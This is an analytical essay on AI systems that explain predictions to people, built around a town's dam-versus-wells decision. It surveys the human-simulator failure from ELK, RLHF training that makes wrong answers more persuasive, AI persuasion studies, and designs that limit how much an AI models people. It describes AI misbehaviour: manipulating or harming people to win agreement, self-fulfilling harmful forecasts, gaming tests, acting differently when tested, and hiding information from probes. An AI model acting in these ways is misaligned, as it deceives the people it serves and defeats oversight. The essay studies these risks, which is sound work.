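An honest explainer and a dishonest one could have the same listener model. In the table above, a system searching for the smallest error would make the two true statements, while one searching for the quickest agreement would tell the lie. Choosing accuracy as the objective might seem to be all that designers need to do.

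Armstrong, who claimed that summarising is most of the problem, also gave reasons why no simple objective works. Suppose a planner rates a summary by whether people will later agree that it was good. *Tools versus agents* describes some plans that might then score highest. One kills everybody and is summarised as "cure all humans", which could score well if the definition of agreement is met when nobody is left alive to disagree. In another, the machine takes over the world and alters people's minds until they agree. Any score that depends on people's reactions gives the planner a reason to change those reactions.

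Armstrong thought that a definition that didn't refer to human reactions would fail differently, because the system would give no weight to anything its designers forgot to include. If the town's designers defined a good report as one with correct figures for money, pasture and river levels, the system would have no reason to mention the road.

Some of Armstrong's readers replied that he had assumed a motive the tool need not have. They argued that a tool can rank plans by how good the outcome would be if people carried them out, without taking into account what people will do when they see the list. That seems right for the ranking, but if the tool also searches for the best way to report the plan, it needs a separate score for reports, and the natural scores all measure the effect on the reader.

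Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky includes an example, from a commenter called Viliam Bur, of an accurate prediction that causes harm. A patient asks a machine how to get rid of his disease as cheaply as possible. The machine answers that he can't, that he will die soon and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It expects him to believe this and kill himself. His death fulfils the prediction that he would die soon and ends the disease at no cost.

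The report helps to bring about what it predicts. In a less extreme case, the system could announce that farming in the valley would end within ten years. Banks might then stop lending to farmers, and farming would end as a result. An accuracy score that compares the listener's beliefs with what later happens can't distinguish a good forecast from a harmful announcement.

The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) describes a failure that needs no odd plans. Suppose a planner makes good predictions, and its developers train a second program to answer questions about them. People mark the answers right or wrong as best they can. The program might learn either of two rules:

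```
Translator:        answer with what the planner predicts
Human simulator:   answer with what the person marking would believe
```

The translator and the human simulator give the same answers when the people marking are right, but the human simulator gets better marks when they are wrong. If the farmer were marking, a translator would say that wells lower the river and lose a mark, while a human simulator would say that they don't and gain one. Replacing him with the hydrologist would solve the problem for that question, but not for any prediction the hydrologist couldn't check, and the town needs a planner most for those predictions.

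The human simulator, which gives the answers it predicts the person marking them would believe, is the clearest case in which the listener model itself is dangerous. Its developers wanted true answers, and nobody asked it to persuade anyone. A program that couldn't predict what the marker would believe couldn't answer this way, though it might still learn cruder ways to please.

### Whether the objective or the listener model does the harm

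Training on human approval can make a language model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which a program learns to predict people's ratings and a language model then learns to get high ratings from that program. Thirty-five people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. After the researchers trained the model to score well with a predictor of people's judgements in this task, approval rose by 6 percentage points but accuracy hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

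These are measurements of b in the formula above. If half of all answers were right and people accepted 90% of the right ones, an accepted answer would have had a 69% chance of being right before the training and 58% after.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. In a second experiment, on programming, the training didn't use human ratings. Ten students had been checking programs mainly with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The students then accepted 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong programs.

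Neither experiment required the model to have information about the particular person judging its answer. The rewards reflected what people in general tend to overlook, so training could fit the answers to a generic listener. The experiments also give some support to Garrabrant's pessimism about inspection. One method detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the models in these experiments.

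More recent experiments on persuasion also suggest that a detailed listener model is unnecessary. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In one test, people could give part of a real £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than that same group.

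The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

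Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether personal information would have helped the AI, and their systems could still adapt to what people wrote. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this would help little if the town voted the next day.

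Studies that did give AI systems personal information disagree about how much it helps. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues held short online debates on social and political questions. When GPT-4 had facts about its opponent such as age, education and political affiliation, the opponent's odds of agreeing more afterwards were about 80% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person. But a much larger study led by Hackenburg, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to persuasion. The larger study is probably the better guide to the average effect. Facts such as age are only level 2 information, so neither study tests what a system could do with a record of someone's false beliefs.

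The game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The target at first prefers proposal C because it doesn't know four of the nine relevant facts. It switches to A, which the persuader wants, if it learns two particular facts, but chooses B if it learns all nine. The persuader can succeed by revealing some facts and withholding others, much as a system could sell the farmer wells by telling him about the road and the power price.

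The first targets were bots that responded only to relevant information. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when the researchers told it what the bot knew and wanted, but no better than chance when o3 had to find this out for itself. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. With human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 had information about what the target knew and valued.

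To persuade a perfectly rational listener, such as the bot, a persuader needs to know what the listener believes and wants. People can be persuaded in other ways, so withholding that information from a system protects them less than it protects the bot. o3, a 2025 model, was weak at asking the right questions and using the answers. Newer models may be better at both, which would reduce the protection further. Moore and colleagues describe o3 as associating cues with behaviour, without the causal understanding of other minds that people use to plan what to say.

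A listener model can also do harm when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. After Chen and colleagues shifted Llama's internal state towards representing a poorer user, Llama answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. Some users may therefore get worse answers than others, even from an AI that has the right ones. To make such errors, the AI only has to place the user in a category (level 2), and a more detailed model of the particular person might prevent some of them.

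Even with the listener model removed, an explainer can mislead by accident. Four of the eight sets of facts that the system could tell the farmer leave out the river, and each of those four leaves him preferring wells. A system that chose a set at random would therefore mislead him half the time. A system that knew what he was missing could inform him every time or mislead him every time, depending on its objective.

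But a dishonest system wouldn't need to know anything about the farmer to mislead him. If it told everyone about the dam's drawbacks and left out those of the wells, he would choose wells. Knowing about its listeners would help it mislead people this didn't work on, such as a voter who already knew about the river but had some other mistaken belief it could exploit.

Accidental omissions are easier to find than deliberate ones. If the town tested a fixed report on thirty farmers by asking them what would happen to the river, it could tell from wrong answers that the report had left something out. A system that could recognise the test might explain groundwater to those thirty and leave it out for everyone else.

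## Separating the prediction of consequences from their explanation

A planner with no model of people couldn't tell a test on thirty farmers from a real report, so it couldn't treat the two differently. This is one reason to divide the town's system in two. One part would learn about gravel, pumps and rainfall, but as little as possible about people, and would predict what the dam and the wells would do. A person or another program would explain the predictions to the farmer. The predicting part might then not have to model the listener, even if a reliable explainer must.

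### Predictors that know little about people

Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that explaining consequences requires modelling the user, but he later described an AI that would model almost no one. The description is in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found. A genie there is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and a behaviorist genie is allowed to represent minds only through an approved class of models. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and it might be easier to make safe, partly because it would be worse at manipulating its programmers.

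Arbital outlines two ways to build an AI that limits how it models minds. A system that can modify itself might detect when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and switch to an approved model. Alternatively, designers might use only algorithms they understand, prevent the system from improving itself, and give it little ability to model people.

The first design needs a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a person, including attempts to predict things that people affect. People affect many things in the valley, including how much water households use. An approved model might be a table of average water use at each temperature. This model would be adequate for ordinary summers, but it wouldn't predict that farmers who heard about the town's wells would rush to drill their own, which would lower the water table further.

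Arbital suggests that, as an exception, the genie might have a more detailed model of some of the programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. This would help it interpret instructions, for example by recognizing that someone who asks for more water doesn't want the valley drained. But a model of what the programmers want wouldn't help the genie tell whether they had understood its report.

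An anonymous commenter on the page objects that people are very unlikely to accept such a large loss of performance for safety. The commenter adds that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something would be deeply wrong with it and it would probably cause trouble in some other way. This point is fair for an AI with hostile goals, but less convincing for ordinary training on human approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, such training made wrong answers more persuasive even though nobody had given the model a hostile goal.

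In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a related design called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger thought such a system could bring huge benefits in areas like protein folding. He also warned that even if it stayed within these subjects, it could build another model that didn't.

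STEM AI depends on users who can state a problem in technical terms and understand the solution in those terms. The hydrologist could ask how far the water table would fall at a given pumping rate and use the answer, but the farmer could do neither. Hubinger thought STEM AI would be poor at helping to align other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on not modeling people. It would presumably be poor at explaining its answers to the farmer for the same reason.

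*Thoughts on Human Models* also argues that an AI without a model of people is harder to make useful, because someone has to turn a vague aim, such as a good water supply, into an exact task that doesn't mention people, and exact tasks usually leave out things that matter. Kumar and Garrabrant also conclude that an AI should model people very well if modelling them is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. This counts against the genie's compromise of a few crude models and fits better with giving the explainer a good model of people and the predictor none.

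### Experts who study the predictor

Hubinger described another design, microscope AI, in which people do the explaining. Developers train a model to predict some data and check that it doesn't also search for ways to achieve a goal. Experts then examine what it has learned and use that knowledge to make decisions. The hydrologist might find that a network trained on the river's data was tracking an unmapped underground channel, and tell the council about it in her own words.

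Hubinger wasn't sure that prediction and search can be separated, because a model that can answer "what is the best action?" probably has to search for one. The town could reduce this problem by comparing the options itself and asking the model only what each would do. Studying a network would take the hydrologist a long time, but Hubinger thought involving people would be only a small drawback where they make just a few important decisions, as the town does.

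The best-documented example of experts learning from a predictor is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind. It became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's internal state. This is better evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts than anything from language models. But chess is a narrow domain with rules that people invented, and the researchers were looking for concepts they already had.

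Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so they compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal state that is at least as strong in the preferred continuation at every step:

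```
Find the v with the smallest Σ|v_i| such that, at every step t,

    v · z_good(t)  ≥  v · z_bad(t)

z_good(t)   internal state at step t of the preferred continuation
z_bad(t)    internal state at step t of a worse one
v           the candidate concept
```

Keeping the sum small makes most of the numbers in v zero, so the concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible. The inequality is reversed when the better continuation is explained by what it avoids. Schut and colleagues searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two stages.

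1. **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move less than 20% of the time. They trained this student on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Is it new to people?** They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

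About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages. The researchers then taught 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
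|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because even the most favourable scores consistent with their counts give about 0.3 if each concept counts equally. The gain would probably still not be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

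It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have learned to expect strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would help settle this. The researchers did make a similar comparison for the AI student, which improved much more after studying examples of a concept than after studying random positions.

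In one of the teaching puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still be better. With the pawn on its original square, White would have been losing.

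AlphaZero has no listener model, but the method that extracted its concepts uses two rough ones. The human games represent what people already know, and the student, itself an AI, represents a person trying to learn. Both are generic listeners. The student learned from the probabilities AlphaZero gave to all possible moves, while the grandmasters saw only example continuations. The filter may therefore have discarded concepts people could have learned and kept some they couldn't. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, warns that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people. It also shows that human knowledge entered through an encyclopedia of openings and when the researchers removed some puzzles by hand.

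The grandmasters had to work out much of the explanation themselves. Schut and colleagues did not describe any concept to them, because they doubted that existing words would fit, and relied on the grandmasters to find the pattern the examples shared. In their paper, the researchers offered descriptions of one concept but admitted that it wasn't obvious what its two examples had in common. An expert may therefore learn to use an idea without being able to state it. The hydrologist might learn from the planner to recognise a bad August in advance and still be unable to tell the council why it would be bad.

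If she could put it into words, she would still have to explain it to the farmer using her own understanding of farmers, so the listener model would be in her head and not in any machine. She might misread the network or overlook the parts that don't resemble hydrology, and probably only another expert who examined the network would notice. Chess players can test an idea by playing it out against a strong program, but nobody in the valley could test the planner's prediction directly until years after the vote.

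### A second AI as translator

The town could instead give the planner's results to a second AI, a translator, that modelled the farmer's beliefs and wrote a report for him. The planner would no longer have a model of the farmer, so it couldn't favour the dam on the grounds that he would be easier to persuade of it, and the translator couldn't change the planner's predictions.

The division is less useful if people see only the translator's report, because a translator that can predict what people approve of could make an honest planner's bad plan look good. The town would need to keep the planner's original output and let someone compare it with the report.

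That comparison would reveal errors and omissions more easily than it would reveal which omissions are harmful. Suppose the planner's output lists 40 consequences and the report mentions six. Someone who knew nothing about the farmer could check whether the six were accurate and list the 34 that were missing. But they would have to know about his cattle to see that leaving out the road mattered more than leaving out the change in water temperature. Checking for harmful omissions therefore requires some of the same information about the listener as writing the report did.

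The town would also have to keep information about readers from flowing back to the planner. If engineers retrained the planner whenever its plans led to unpopular reports, it would gradually learn what people accept, even though it never received data about readers directly.

Training the translator on people's grades could also turn it into a human simulator, which gives the answer the grader would give. In 2021 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, considered preventing this by hiding information about people from the AI, so that it couldn't easily predict their answers and would have to answer honestly. He identified two ways this failure could arise, and hiding information helps with only one.

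An AI might already have a model of how people think, perhaps because it had to predict how they would use water. It might then reuse that model to answer questions. An AI with no information about people would have no such model. But Christiano thought that some information would inevitably leak in. For example, the canals and river gauges in the valley show what people consider worth moving or measuring. He worried that a partial leak could produce something between an honest translator and a human simulator.

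An AI could also start with no model of people and build one from the marks its answers receive. If the farmer marked a thousand answers about the valley, the AI could learn to convert its own picture of the valley into his and answer from that. Christiano concluded that hiding information can't prevent this, because the training itself gives the AI people's judgements.

Hiding information is also hard to enforce. Developers could train a second program to extract facts about people from the AI's internal state, and train the AI to make that program fail. But the test means little if the program already knows those facts or can learn them elsewhere. If the hidden fact were a secret number, developers could repeat the training with many different numbers and see whether the program ever did better than guessing, but they can't repeat it in worlds with different kinds of people. They could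 give the program too little time or computing power to learn the facts independently, but then the AI might hide the facts in a form that such a weak program would miss.

More broadly, Christiano worried that safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable AI. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people well, though he was willing to return to hiding information if everything else failed. For the town, this suggests that keeping the planner ignorant of people may be worthwhile, but the translator needs some other safeguard.

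### Answers in a fixed vocabulary

The town could do without a translator if the planner filled in a form using terms that people had defined in advance, such as cost, area of pasture flooded and monthly river flow at the bridge. Such a planner would be close to the readable one that Yudkowsky conceded might be possible.

A form has an advantage in training because engineers can check a prediction of the river's flow against a gauge at the bridge. A planner that predicted people's beliefs instead would lose marks whenever those beliefs were wrong. The engineers could train the planner on records from other valleys without asking anybody what they thought. This protection covers only things that instruments can measure and that have already happened somewhere. It doesn't cover explanations of why the river falls, or predictions about a kind of scheme that nobody has built.

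Anything without an entry on the form is lost. If nobody had thought to include roads, the planner could predict that water would cover 300 metres of the road but would have nowhere to report it. The reasons for a prediction may also be lost. If the August figure depended on a quantity that no hydrologist has named, the form would show the correct figure but not its cause.

A reader of the finished report can't easily see what the form leaves out. The town could publish the blank form before running the planner and ask residents what is missing. The farmer might well notice that the form has no entry for roads. The planner could also flag large physical changes that no entry covers, such as the flooded strip, even if it has no information that people drive there. But size is a poor guide to importance, so this could miss the most important unlisted change.

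In this case, the designers build a generic listener model into the form when they choose its entries. That model can't be used to mislead one particular reader, but it also doesn't correct a reader's false belief unless the designers expected that belief.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions. They try to make it safe by giving it no goals of its own in the world, which is different from limiting what it knows about people. Their methods include fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and restricting the system to counterfactual questions. They hope people could then use it for research, including on how to build smarter AI safely.

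Both methods would affect how the system explains its answers. If its training objective doesn't depend on how readers react, the system gets no reward for pleasing or persuading them, but it also gets no correction when they misunderstand. We could also ask the system a counterfactual question, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This would stop it from choosing a forecast because announcing it would make it come true, as with the prediction that farming in the valley would end. It would also leave the system no reason to choose words for their effect on readers.

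Neither restriction makes a theory of the river understandable to the farmer. The system could state its theories in ordinary language, but its designers would then have to make sure that the words meant what readers took them to mean, and using readers' ratings to check this would bring back Christiano's problem. The town could also ask the system, for example, what a farmer who had read a given report would expect the river to do in August, and use the answers to choose between reports without giving the system a goal. But the system would then contain a detailed model of the listener, and the people asking the questions would be carrying out the search that Yudkowsky described in 2012, in which an explanation is chosen by its effect on the listener.
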